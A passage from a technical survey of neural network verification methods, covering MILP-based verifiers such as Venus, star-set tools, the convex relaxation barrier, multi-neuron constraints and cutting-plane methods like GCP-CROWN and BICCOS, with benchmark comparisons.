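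To choose which input to split, Venus tries halving each input's range and computes the share of neurons that are stable in each half. It then splits the input with the highest average share. A scoring rule weighs the improvement in stability against the depth of splitting. When another split no longer looks worthwhile, Venus encodes that piece of the input region as a MILP and passes it to Gurobi. Several processes do the splitting while others solve the pieces.

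Its own contribution is to look for dependencies, meaning cases where the state of one neuron determines the state of another. Suppose p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ + x₂ − 1, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Both neurons are unstable, but whenever p is inactive, q must be inactive too. Venus can express this as

δ_q ≤ δ_p,

which rules out one of the four combinations of states. Because this applies to every combination of the other neurons, a single dependency removes a quarter of all the combinations in the network.

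Dependencies also occur between consecutive layers. Suppose the upper bound on a neuron's input is 1, including a contribution of 2 from an unstable neuron in the previous layer. Switching off the earlier neuron lowers the bound to −1, which makes the later neuron inactive. Symbolic propagation and input splitting both help the dependency analysis because tighter bounds reveal more of these dependencies.

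Venus looks for dependencies during the search, when the solver has fixed some neurons and more relations hold. Such a dependency may hold only in the current branch. Venus therefore adds terms that equal zero inside the branch and at least 1 outside it, so the constraint has no effect elsewhere. Checking pairs of neurons takes time, and the average running time was lowest when Venus did it only about once in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities.

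Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with NSVerify, Neurify and Marabou, with a one-hour limit per query. Venus settled 170 of 172 ACAS Xu queries in about five and a half hours, while NSVerify settled 6 before reaching a 24-hour limit for the whole set. On a digit classifier with 1,024 neurons, Venus settled all 100 queries in 5,953 seconds, while NSVerify settled 95 in 26,907 seconds. Both settled all 100 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, but NSVerify took eight times as long.

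Venus ran on ACAS Xu with its dependency analysis switched off, so its improvement over NSVerify there must come from input splitting, better bounds and parallel processing rather than dependencies. Neurify settled 167 ACAS Xu queries, almost as many as Venus. On the queries that Venus, Neurify and Marabou all settled, Neurify averaged 17 seconds and Venus 36. Neurify did much worse on the image classifiers, settling 65 digit queries and 76 CIFAR-10 queries. It ran out of memory on the other 35 digit queries. Venus had more parallel processes in these tests than Neurify had threads, so their times are hard to compare.

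An ablation on the digit classifier shows more clearly what each part contributes. One version tightened the relaxation further by adding the constraints of an "ideal" encoding, an idea from *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018). The last column covers only images that every version settled.

| Version | Settled, of 100 | Total seconds | Average seconds |
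|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding | 98 | 13,555 | 38.2 |
| With input splitting | 98 | 11,410 | 42.6 |
| With the ideal encoding | 100 | 6,778 | 36.0 |
| With dependencies | 98 | 9,729 | 25.8 |
| With everything | 100 | 5,953 | 26.5 |

The totals exaggerate the differences, because the two unsettled images add as much as 7,200 seconds to three of the rows. On the images that every version settled, dependencies reduced the average time by about a third, and input splitting increased it slightly, as expected with 784 inputs. The ideal encoding helped mainly with the hardest images. The experiment did not vary symbolic interval propagation separately, so it does not show how much the borrowed bounds contributed.

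By 2021, Venus computed those bounds in a more refined way. According to its entry in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, it chose each neuron's linear relaxation to reduce the error in later layers, instead of treating each neuron separately.

### α-CROWN with a MILP solver

α,β-CROWN takes the same approach with stronger bounds. It computes the intermediate bounds with α-CROWN, inserts them into a MILP encoding and gives the encoding to Gurobi. This replaces the thousands of linear programs in the method of Tjeng and colleagues with a computation that runs on a GPU. Any neuron that α-CROWN proves stable also loses its binary variable. The gain comes only from the second hidden layer onwards, since interval arithmetic is already exact in the first.

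*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists this combination among the methods of α,β-CROWN, and the tool's 2026 entry still includes it. In both years, the tool's developers reserved it for smaller networks and relied mainly on their own GPU-based branch and bound. The competition scores cover the whole tool, so they do not show how many instances the MILP solver settled.

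Other recent verifiers use a MILP solver for part of the work. Ladner and colleagues describe Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent that uses bound propagation on a GPU and can pass selected pieces of a problem to a MILP solver. One of its two developers is Elena Botoeva, the first author of the Venus paper. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, combines MILP solving with bound propagation, zonotopes and tuned slopes.

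### Satisfiability-style solvers

Marabou is a different kind of exact solver, but it can use fast bounds in much the same way. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the basic procedure for verifiers of this type. The verifier first gives an LP solver only the linear constraints of the query. If no solution exists, the property is true. If the LP solver finds a solution that also satisfies every ReLU, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU, splits the query into two subqueries, one for each state of that ReLU, and repeats the process on both.

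An extra variable for h − z reduces the computation these splits need, because the verifier can make them by changing bounds, without adding equations to the linear program. This difference is never negative, and it is zero when the neuron is active, so the verifier can fix the neuron as active by lowering the variable's upper bound to 0. The verifier can fix the neuron as inactive by lowering the upper bound of h to 0.

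These verifiers split rarely and spend more effort on tightening bounds, because a neuron doesn't need to be split once its bounds rule out one of its two states. Marabou 2.0, released in 2024, computes bounds with DeepPoly-style backward propagation, whereas Reluplex derived them from the equations in its linear program.

### Star sets

nnenum and NNV belong to a further family of exact methods, which compute the set of all possible outputs instead of searching for a counterexample. Both represent sets of values as star sets. A star set has a centre c, a list of direction vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients that multiply them. It contains every point

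c + t₁v₁ + … + tₘvₘ

whose coefficients t₁ to tₘ satisfy the constraints. If the constraints only require each coefficient to lie between −1 and 1, the star set is a zonotope.

A linear layer is easy to apply because it transforms only the star set's centre and directions, not its constraints. In the two-neuron network, the inputs are x₁ = t₁ and x₂ = t₂, so the first layer produces a = t₁ + t₂ and b = t₁ − t₂. At an unstable ReLU, an exact method makes two copies of the star set. For neuron a, one copy gains the constraint t₁ + t₂ ≥ 0 and keeps a unchanged, while the other gains t₁ + t₂ ≤ 0 and sets a to zero. The number of star sets can double at every unstable neuron. A faster alternative keeps a single star set, adds a new coefficient for the neuron's output and confines it to Planet's triangle, but the result is only an approximation.

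Both options require knowing whether the neuron is unstable. With general constraints on the coefficients, finding out takes up to two linear programs for each neuron in each star set. A zonotope needs none, because its largest value in any coordinate is the centre plus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients' multipliers. Verifiers can therefore keep a zonotope that encloses each star set and check its bounds before solving any linear programs.

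Suppose the search has already added the constraint t₁ + t₂ ≥ 0, and the verifier next processes a neuron with input t₁ − t₂ + 3. The zonotope does not include the added constraint, but its range of [1, 5] already proves that the neuron is active. For a neuron with input t₁ + t₂ + 0.5, the zonotope gives [−1.5, 2.5], so the neuron could be active or inactive. A linear program that includes the constraint gives a minimum of 0.5, which proves that this neuron is active too. Because the zonotope always contains the star set, any state it proves is correct, and the verifier needs the LP solver only when the zonotope does not prove whether a neuron is active or inactive.

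According to Kaulen and colleagues, nnenum's developers have also added preliminary support for bounds in the style of DeepPoly and CROWN alongside the zonotopes. NNV first runs the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries a loose approximation with star sets, then a tighter one with zonotope filtering. It uses the exact method only if these fail and it is practical for the network.

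### The exact solver as a last resort

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses fast bounds for most of the verification and a MILP solver for the cases they leave unresolved. It verifies that a classifier keeps its label when a few pixels change by any amount. This is difficult because there are so many ways to choose the pixels. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five.

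FocusBranch splits the problem by restricting which pixels can change. Each piece is defined by a set of pixels and the minimum number of changes that must fall inside it if all the allowed changes are used. Linear bound propagation gives a formula in the inputs, which FocusBranch uses to calculate how much each pixel could add. Suppose four pixels could add 5, 4, 3 and 1, and two may change. The largest possible increase is 9, but it falls to 5 + 3 = 8 in a piece where at least one change must be among the last two pixels, so the bound is tighter. FocusBranch keeps splitting until it has either proved each piece or specified every pixel that may change in it. If the bound still fails on a fully specified piece, FocusBranch encodes the piece as a MILP, as Tjeng and colleagues did, and solves it with Gurobi.

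FocusBranch verified 2,799 of 3,189 instances, in which up to three, four, five or six pixels could change. In 206 of those 2,799 (7.4%), it called Gurobi, an exact MILP solver, at least once to finish the proof, because the fast bounds had failed on at least one piece that it could not split any further. The 7.4% excludes the 390 instances that FocusBranch failed to verify. Deng and colleagues report that it relied heavily on Gurobi for two of the 13 networks, the largest one and a colour-image classifier.

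Gurobi, a MILP solver, verified 1,245 instances on fully connected networks when used alone, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch. On convolutional networks it verified none, while FocusBranch verified 1,200. Using Gurobi alone was therefore reasonable only on the simpler, fully connected networks.

Deng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for keeping Gurobi. When they used α,β-CROWN for the leftover pieces instead, it was ten times slower on average. They tested this only on their smallest network, with 384 neurons, and with at most three pixels changing. The leftover problems were therefore tiny, and the result might be different on larger ones.

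### Where an exact solver is worth the cost

These results favour an exact solver when fast bounds leave few neurons unstable or branching leaves only small pieces. They also favour one when neurons are strongly correlated, because the MILP solver did best on the networks Bunel and colleagues built with such neurons.

An exact solver also helps when the smallest harmful change to an image is close to the largest change allowed. On one digit classifier, with pixel changes of up to 0.4, an attack found counterexamples for 39.2% of test images, and the best earlier incomplete method showed only that at most 62.5% were vulnerable. The verifier from Tjeng and colleagues settled every image and found that 49.0% were vulnerable. The attack had missed about a fifth of these, most often when the smallest harmful change was close to the limit.

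The main drawback is that solving time can rise steeply with the number of unstable neurons. On the 500-neuron network in the table above, the MILP verifier timed out on 372 images that an incomplete method based on semidefinite programming proved robust.

Exact solvers also make less use of GPUs. MILP-based tools such as Venus instead gain speed by running several solver processes at once on a CPU, which takes a lot of hardware. Deng and colleagues' server could not run a competing verifier at its original setting of 50 simultaneous MILP processes, and that tool's earlier results came from a machine with 2 terabytes of memory. In NNV, the methods that give full guarantees all run on a CPU, and only a statistical method with probabilistic guarantees uses the GPU.

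Licences are a smaller obstacle. Gurobi is a listed requirement for three of the top four tools in the 2026 competition, though α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks. NeuralSAT uses it for linear programs. Free solvers can do some of the same work. nnenum uses GLPK by default, with Gurobi as an option. n2v, a new Python successor to NNV, solves its linear programs in batches with the open-source solver HiGHS.

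## Using exact solvers to tighten fast bounds

Without splitting, none of the linear bound propagation methods described so far gets an upper bound on y below 3 in the two-neuron network, although y never exceeds 2. Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN does not help, because it changes only the lower lines and the error comes from the upper lines, which are already as low as a straight line can be. An exact solver finds the true maximum because it accounts for how the two neurons behave together. Some verifiers therefore use exact solvers, or techniques taken from them, to give the fast methods tighter bounds or extra constraints.

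### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, identified a limit shared by all methods that enclose the graph of each activation function in a convex region, one neuron at a time, using only the bounds on that neuron's input. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is Planet's triangle. The best bound of this kind therefore comes from a linear program that uses triangles throughout, with intermediate bounds computed by further linear programs of the same type. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN, DeepPoly and, before it branches, α-CROWN can at best equal this bound. α-CROWN's advantage over an LP solver came from improving the intermediate bounds, but here the LP solver improves them too.

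A verifier can also keep the activation functions exact and turn the equations that connect them into penalty terms, each with its own multiplier. The problem then separates into small parts, and any choice of multipliers gives a sound bound. The theorem of Salman and colleagues also shows that the best of these bounds equals that of the best neuron-by-neuron relaxation, so keeping the activation functions exact does not make the best bound tighter. The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, as well as max-pooling over separate windows. It does not cover semidefinite programming, branching or exact solvers.

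To find out how much the limit matters in practice, the group computed it for real networks, solving linear programs for every hidden neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The three middle columns give proven upper bounds on the percentage of test images that the network could misclassify after an allowed change. The last column gives the percentage for which the MILP solver found a change that causes a misclassification.

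| Training | Largest pixel change | Fast bound propagation | LP for every neuron | MILP, one-hour limit | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 75.85 | 65.70 | 48.67 | 20.43 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 13.40 | 10.04 | 5.78 | 4.18 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 71.34 | 61.59 | 34.37 | 16.25 |
| With an LP-based bound | 0.1 | 18.32 | 17.24 | 14.45 | 14.45 |

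In the third row, solving a linear program for every neuron closed only about a quarter of the gap between the fast bound and the MILP bound. The MILP solver timed out on some images, so the true gap is larger. The barrier has little effect in the last row, because that network's training had made it easy to verify.

Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest safe pixel change around ten images from each of two datasets. On digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the changes they could prove safe were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful change an attack found. For CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2. An attack can miss smaller harmful changes, so the relaxation may not cause the whole gap.

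On the two-neuron network, the limit is exactly 3, reached at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where a and b both equal 1 and each triangle allows an output of 1.5. This limit applies only when each neuron is described solely by the range of its own input. Christian Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), get past the barrier by relaxing a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, while still treating one neuron at a time. In the example, a = x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1. Since 1 + x₂ is never negative, ReLU(a) ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, ReLU(b) ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding the two gives y ≤ 2. A neuron with many inputs has a huge number of these bounds, so the verifier has to search for the useful ones. In tests on a public set of networks, their fast propagation method beat the best method that the barrier allows.

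A constraint on both neurons together also gives the exact answer without a split:

ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2.

The constraint holds because the possible pairs (a, b) form a diamond on which |a| + |b| ≤ 2. In this tiny network, the constraint is the same bound that the verifier has to prove. In a larger one, it is hard to find useful constraints of this kind without solving the whole problem first.

### Refining the bounds of selected neurons

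*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents RefineZono. It propagates zonotopes through the network as DeepZ does, but also uses MILP or LP solvers to tighten the bounds of selected hidden neurons before relaxing them.

Suppose the two-neuron network is the start of a deeper one, and a neuron in the next layer has the input

r = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − 2.5.

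DeepZ's range for the sum is [−1, 3], so r ranges over [−3.5, 0.5] and the neuron looks unstable. A linear program with triangle relaxations raises r's lower limit to −2.5 but leaves its upper limit at 0.5. A MILP solver proves that the sum never exceeds 2, so r is at most −0.5. The neuron is therefore inactive, and DeepZ can replace its output with zero instead of adding another error variable.

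A MILP for one neuron only has to include the layers before it, so it grows with depth. RefineZono therefore uses MILP in early layers and the faster LP in later ones. If the MILP solver times out, the best bound it has reached is still sound.

The experiment by Salman and colleagues suggests how much LP refinement can achieve alone. They refined every neuron, and this still left 61.59% of images unproved in the third row of the table. A tool like RefineZono can get past the barrier only through its MILP calls.

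### Constraints on several neurons at once

kPoly, from the same group in 2019, relaxes small groups of ReLUs in a layer jointly. For the two-neuron network, it needs limits on a + b and a − b as well as on a and b. Bound propagation gives these easily: a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂, so both lie in [−2, 2]. Together, the limits describe the diamond exactly. The method then divides the diamond into four parts according to the signs of a and b, applies the ReLUs to each part, where they are linear, and finds the smallest convex shape that contains all four results. One face of that shape is the constraint ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2.

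The number of parts doubles with every neuron added to a group, so the groups must be small. PRIMA, a successor by Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues, reduces the computation by approximating the convex shape. Both methods pass their constraints to an LP solver. They are incomplete because they do not split the problem when the bound is too loose.

MN-BaB, which Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, uses PRIMA's constraints inside branch and bound and replaces the LP solver with bound propagation on a GPU. It gives each joint constraint a multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for each split. In the example, 2 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) is never negative, so adding γ times this quantity, with γ ≥ 0, preserves an upper bound:

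y ≤ (1 − γ)(ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)) + 2γ.

For γ between 0 and 1, the usual upper lines bound the right-hand side above by 3(1 − γ) + 2γ = 3 − γ. This bound falls from the old value of 3 at γ = 0 to 2 at γ = 1. MN-BaB uses gradient steps to adjust γ together with the slopes of the lower lines and the multipliers for splits.

MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose the next neuron to split. A positive γ means that the constraint is affecting the bound, so MN-BaB favours neurons with large coefficients in such constraints. BaBSR and FSB ignore the joint constraints, so they can misestimate how much a split would help. MN-BaB can also adjust a neuron's score for the computation its split requires, since some splits require much more than others.

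Ferrari and colleagues argue that joint constraints matter most on large networks whose training did not make them easy to verify. Such networks have many unstable neurons, so each split removes only a small part of the total relaxation error. They report that MN-BaB raised the proportion of images proved robust by up to 28% on challenging networks. But on oval21, a set of 30 properties of CIFAR-10 classifiers from the 2021 competition, it proved 10 within 12 minutes each, while α,β-CROWN had proved 11 without joint constraints.

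Earlier results for the group's methods come from ERAN, a toolbox that includes DeepZ, DeepPoly, RefineZono and kPoly. On three CIFAR-10 networks in the 2020 competition, ERAN left 5%, 9% and 0% of properties unsettled after an hour and averaged between 546 and 806 seconds. β-CROWN later left at most 3% unsettled on each network and was much faster. The ERAN figures cover the whole toolbox, so we can't tell from them what RefineZono or kPoly contributed.

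Generating joint constraints for a whole network takes a lot of computation, and most of the constraints may not affect the result. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them for only a few neurons. Their method first bounds every neuron separately. If those bounds do not settle the query, it selects some neurons, generates joint constraints for them, uses the constraints to tighten the bounds, and repeats the process. It selects neurons using rules designed for splitting, which already identify the neurons whose relaxation is most harmful. The method can run before the verifier makes any splits, and it does not have to solve a MILP.

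Shmuel and Katz added this method to Marabou and tested it on fully connected digit classifiers. It settled 49% more queries than standard Marabou, with a 17% shorter running time. They compared it only with Marabou's other bounding methods, so the results do not show how it would perform in a GPU verifier that already tunes its slopes.

### Cutting planes from a MILP solver

MILP solvers tighten their relaxations with cutting planes, many of which rely on some variables being integers. For example, suppose δ must be 0 or 1 and the constraints imply 2δ ≤ 1. The relaxation allows δ = 0.5, but the only integer solution is δ = 0, so the solver can add the cut δ ≤ 0 without excluding any true solutions.

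*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that cutting planes helped considerably on hard problems. Given intermediate bounds from α-CROWN, Gurobi proved 15 of the 30 oval21 properties, four more than any tool in the 2021 competition. It often needed little or no branching because its cuts had already tightened the bound. But Gurobi was slow when it did have to branch, and the faster GPU verifiers could not use general cuts. The paper's method, GCP-CROWN, adds these cuts to bound propagation.

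A cut can combine the input z, the output h and the binary variable δ of any neurons in any layers. Move everything to one side, so that the cut has the form

d − (weighted sum of these variables) ≥ 0.

GCP-CROWN multiplies the left-hand side of the cut by a number β ≥ 0 and adds the product to the quantity being bounded from above. During the backward pass, each term in h changes the coefficient of its neuron's output, and each term in z changes the coefficient of its neuron's input. A split on a neuron is a cut that contains a single z, so β-CROWN is a special case of GCP-CROWN.

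Terms in δ are new to bound propagation, because the usual relaxation of a ReLU leaves δ out. Take the cut δₐ ≥ 1, which requires neuron a to be active. GCP-CROWN adds β(δₐ − 1) to ReLU(a). It then finds the largest value this can take for a given a when δₐ may be any number between 0 and 1. With the limits −2 and 2, and β between 0 and 2, the answer is

ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1 − β(2 − a)/4.

At β = 0 this is the ordinary upper line, a/2 + 1. As β grows, the line tilts around the point (2, 2), and at β = 2 it becomes simply a, the formula for an active neuron. If the cut δ_b ≥ 1 also holds, then β = 1 for both neurons gives

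y ≤ 0.75(a + b) + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.5,

which is enough to prove y < 2.6. When one cut involves several neurons, the same β tilts all of their lines together, so the bound takes account of the connection between them. As in β-CROWN, gradient steps look for good values of β. The result can fall slightly short of an LP solver's, because GCP-CROWN fixes some of the linear program's multipliers by formula instead of optimising them.

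Zhang and colleagues used the commercial solver CPLEX to generate the cuts, since Gurobi cannot export its own. They switched off branching in CPLEX and ran it on the CPU while the verifier searched on the GPU. The verifier regularly collects any new cuts and applies them to all later pieces. If none arrive, it works like β-CROWN. It examines the easiest pieces first, so the hard ones can use the stronger cuts that CPLEX produces later.

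The table gives averages over 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit. The middle column shows results for Gurobi with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

| Network | β-CROWN: seconds | β-CROWN: branches | Gurobi: seconds | GCP-CROWN: seconds | GCP-CROWN: branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 | 208,018 | 336 | 4.1 | 2,581 |
| Wide | 78 | 116,913 | 204 | 3.0 | 2,095 |
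| Deep | 5.7 | 41 | 77 | 3.9 | 111 |

GCP-CROWN settled every property. β-CROWN timed out on 3% of the properties for the base network and 2% for the wide one, and these timeouts account for most of its average time. On the base network, three one-hour timeouts add 108 seconds to the average, while the other 97 properties took about 10 seconds each. The cuts therefore helped mainly by making a few hard properties solvable. On the deep network, where β-CROWN already needed few branches, GCP-CROWN used more branches and saved less than two seconds. The β-CROWN times come from an earlier paper, so hardware may explain some of the difference.

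The gain was larger on oval21. GCP-CROWN proved 23 of the 30 properties, Venus2 (a later version of Venus) proved 17, and α,β-CROWN's 2021 entry proved 11. At most 27 could be proved, because an attack had found counterexamples for the other three. The paper's text gives 22 for GCP-CROWN, but 23 matches its timeout rate. On 72 properties of residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, GCP-CROWN proved 63 within five minutes each, α,β-CROWN 58 and Gurobi 46.

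To study the cuts, the group divided the oval21 instances into 270 comparisons between labels. α-CROWN proved most of them immediately, leaving 39 that needed cuts or branching. CPLEX supplied an average of 1,683 cuts for each of these. A proof needs a lower bound above zero, and before branching the average was −2.54. The cuts raised that average by 0.51 and proved only 4 of the 39 without branching.

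Almost all of these cuts (65,301 of 65,647) involved more than one layer, and every one contained at least one binary variable. kPoly and PRIMA relate the inputs and outputs of neurons within a single layer, so they could not have produced these cuts.

### Cuts from branches already ruled out

A MILP solver may fail to produce any cuts for a large network before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) presents BICCOS, a method that avoids the solver by deriving cuts from the verifier's own search. Whenever the verifier proves the property on a piece, no counterexample can have that piece's combination of neuron states. NeuralSAT stores this fact as a conflict clause, while BICCOS writes it as a linear constraint. The constraint can tighten a bound before the search has split on the neurons involved.

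Let A be the neurons that are active in the proved piece and I the inactive ones. The cut is

(sum of δ over A) − (sum of δ over I) ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of neurons in A. Only the combination in the proved piece violates it. For the piece of the two-neuron problem where a is active and b is inactive, the cut is δₐ − δ_b ≤ 0. Unlike most cuts from a MILP solver, it can exclude real inputs, but only inputs for which the verifier has already proved the property. No counterexample is lost.

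This cut does not improve the bound, because the relaxation reaches its maximum of 3 with both variables at 0.75, which satisfies the cut. It also does not help later in the same search, which never returns to that combination. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the list of neurons. Here b's inactivity is enough by itself, so BICCOS can drop a and add the stronger cut δ_b ≥ 1. The piece where a is inactive similarly gives δₐ ≥ 1. These two cuts were enough to prove the property in the GCP-CROWN example above.

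BICCOS chooses which neurons to drop by scoring each one on how much the bound improved when the search split on it. It keeps any neuron whose split has a positive multiplier, drops some of the lowest-scoring others, and recomputes the bound. If the bound still proves the property, BICCOS adds the shorter cut and tries to shorten it further. It can also merge cuts. For example, adding δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 to δ₁ − δ₂ ≤ 0 gives 2δ₁ ≤ 1, so δ₁ must be 0.

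Two changes to the search produce better cuts. BICCOS examines pieces with few splits first, since the resulting cuts are short and apply widely. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow search trees that split on different neurons. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others, where it may rule out pieces that those trees' own splits could not. After a short time, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often, along with the cuts from every tree.

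Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN for comparison. The table shows how many properties each verifier proved on three competition benchmarks. The last column gives the number of properties for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could prove more.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | BICCOS | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 (small CIFAR-10 networks) | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
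| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

Solver cuts helped a lot on the small networks but not at all on the large ones, which had 14 to 32 million parameters. BICCOS helped on both. It also reduced the average time on TinyImageNet from 29 seconds to 14. On oval22, it proved one more property than GCP-CROWN but took almost twice as long (60 seconds against 32).

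### Tighter bounds or more branching

A verifier could use the time it spends tightening bounds to make more splits instead. The following table compares the two approaches on image classifiers. It shows the percentage of images each method proved robust, out of 200 per network. β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS had 200 seconds per image, and MN-BaB had 600. PRIMA does not branch.

| Network | PRIMA | MN-BaB | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Most possible |
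|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44.5 | – | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial training | 41.5 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small, mixed training | 37.5 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarial training | 38.0 | – | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |

The results for joint constraints favour fast bounds. β-CROWN relaxes each neuron separately, yet it beat PRIMA on all of these networks and beat MN-BaB wherever both ran, with a third of the time limit. Joint constraints can still be useful, because the tools differ in other ways, including their code and how they choose neurons to split, but the tighter relaxation did not make up for those differences.

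The comparison between β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN is cleaner because they share most of their code. GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts, verified more images on six of the seven networks in the full test, including three of the four shown. On the seventh, the digit classifier, it verified one fewer. A difference this small means little, because GCP-CROWN was three images ahead on the same network in the group's 2022 test.

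The cuts also make each branch slower. On the base network in the earlier one-hour test, GCP-CROWN took about 1.6 milliseconds of total running time per branch, compared with about 0.6 for β-CROWN. The cuts were still clearly worthwhile because GCP-CROWN needed only about one-eightieth as many branches. They are not worthwhile when they save few branches or arrive too late, as apparently happened with solver cuts on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

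BICCOS verified the most images on all seven networks. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 18 seconds per image, compared with 6 for β-CROWN, partly because it settled harder images. On small networks, BICCOS can also use cuts from a MILP solver, so its lead there may not come entirely from the cuts it infers itself.

Like cutting planes, updates to intermediate bounds can make branching more efficient. Clip-and-Verify, the later method from Zhou and colleagues, makes these updates with little computation and gained about as much as the inferred cuts in BICCOS. It proved 126 properties on CIFAR-100 and 140 on TinyImageNet, compared with 125 and 140 for BICCOS. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's 2026 competition entry still used cuts from both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

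## How techniques pass from one tool to another

α,β-CROWN's developers created most of its main techniques themselves, in a series of papers that began with CROWN in 2018. Other teams got similar techniques by various routes. Some reimplemented an idea from a paper, some imported another group's library, some called a separate program such as Gurobi, and some reached the same idea on their own. A team that imports a library gets its speed and also its bugs, while a team that works from a paper gets only the idea, and its own version may perform quite differently.

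### How to tell where a technique came from

Developers' statements and citations are the best evidence of reimplementation. For example, Bright's developers cite the papers on DeepPoly, α-CROWN and β-CROWN for its bound propagation. They wrote Bright with JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, whereas α,β-CROWN uses another library, PyTorch, so they probably rewrote the methods instead of importing them.

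A group can get different results even when it reimplements its own tool. In 2026, n2v, the Python successor to the MATLAB tool NNV, settled 118 of 186 ACAS Xu instances, while NNV settled 177. On a benchmark of fully connected image classifiers with short time limits, n2v settled 145 of 180 instances and NNV settled 104.

A shared library can be identified from the code, which has to import it, and developers usually name it as well. A separate program appears in the installation and licence requirements, but these show only that a tool can call the program, not how much the tool relies on it. The listed requirements can also be incomplete. Ladner and colleagues' summary table of tools shows no external licence for Bright or vibecheck, although both teams list Gurobi in their own entries.

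Some developers avoid outside solvers on purpose. The project policy for *ny*, alabsystems' verifier written in Rust, forbids using any third-party LP, MILP or satisfiability solver to reach a verdict.

Independent discovery is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that one group did not know about the other's work. The dates and citations of the CROWN and DeepPoly papers are good evidence that the two were developed separately, but not conclusive, since a missing citation can be an oversight.

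Similarity alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because the mathematics often leaves only one good choice. For example, only one straight line lies as low as possible above an unstable ReLU, so any group that looks for it will find the same one. A shared arbitrary choice would be stronger evidence, but CROWN and DeepPoly treat ties differently when they choose the lower line, as one might expect if the groups worked separately.

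Two tools can also look alike because someone later described them in the same terms. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound, but this does not mean that either tool's developers took the scheme from the other.

### Where NeuralSAT's parts came from

NeuralSAT borrows techniques from several sources. Its overall design, DPLL(T), comes from general-purpose constraint solvers. Its theory solver checks whether a counterexample could exist with the neuron states chosen so far.

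*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes what NeuralSAT's theory solver does at each step. An LP solver first checks whether the linear constraints that follow from the neuron states chosen so far have a solution, ignoring neurons whose states are still open. If they do, the LP solver narrows the input ranges, and linear bound propagation uses the narrower ranges to bound the output and the hidden neurons. If the output bound rules out a counterexample, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backtracks. Otherwise, it fixes the state of any neuron that the new bounds have made stable and chooses another neuron to split.

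NeuralSAT chooses which neuron to split using FSB, the rule that tries out splits on a shortlist of neurons, which Duong and colleagues credit to earlier work on branch and bound. NeuralSAT thus combines a search method from satisfiability solvers, a splitting rule and linear bounds from other neural network verifiers, and an LP solver that it calls as a separate program. Its developers later adapted its search components for another verifier, VeriStable (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*).

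NeuralSAT also restarts its search, another technique from satisfiability solving. After a set number of assignments (such as 300) or a set time (such as 50 seconds), it discards its current choices and tries the neurons in a different order. It keeps the clauses it has learned, since they remain true in any order. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would probably not help a verifier that learns no clauses, because it would carry nothing over between attempts.

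BICCOS does something similar when it grows several shallow search trees and keeps the cuts from all of them. Its developers may have got the idea from NeuralSAT, which came first, or both groups may have drawn on satisfiability solvers, which already used restarts in the 1990s. Without a citation or a statement from the developers, the resemblance is not enough to tell which.

### auto_LiRPA

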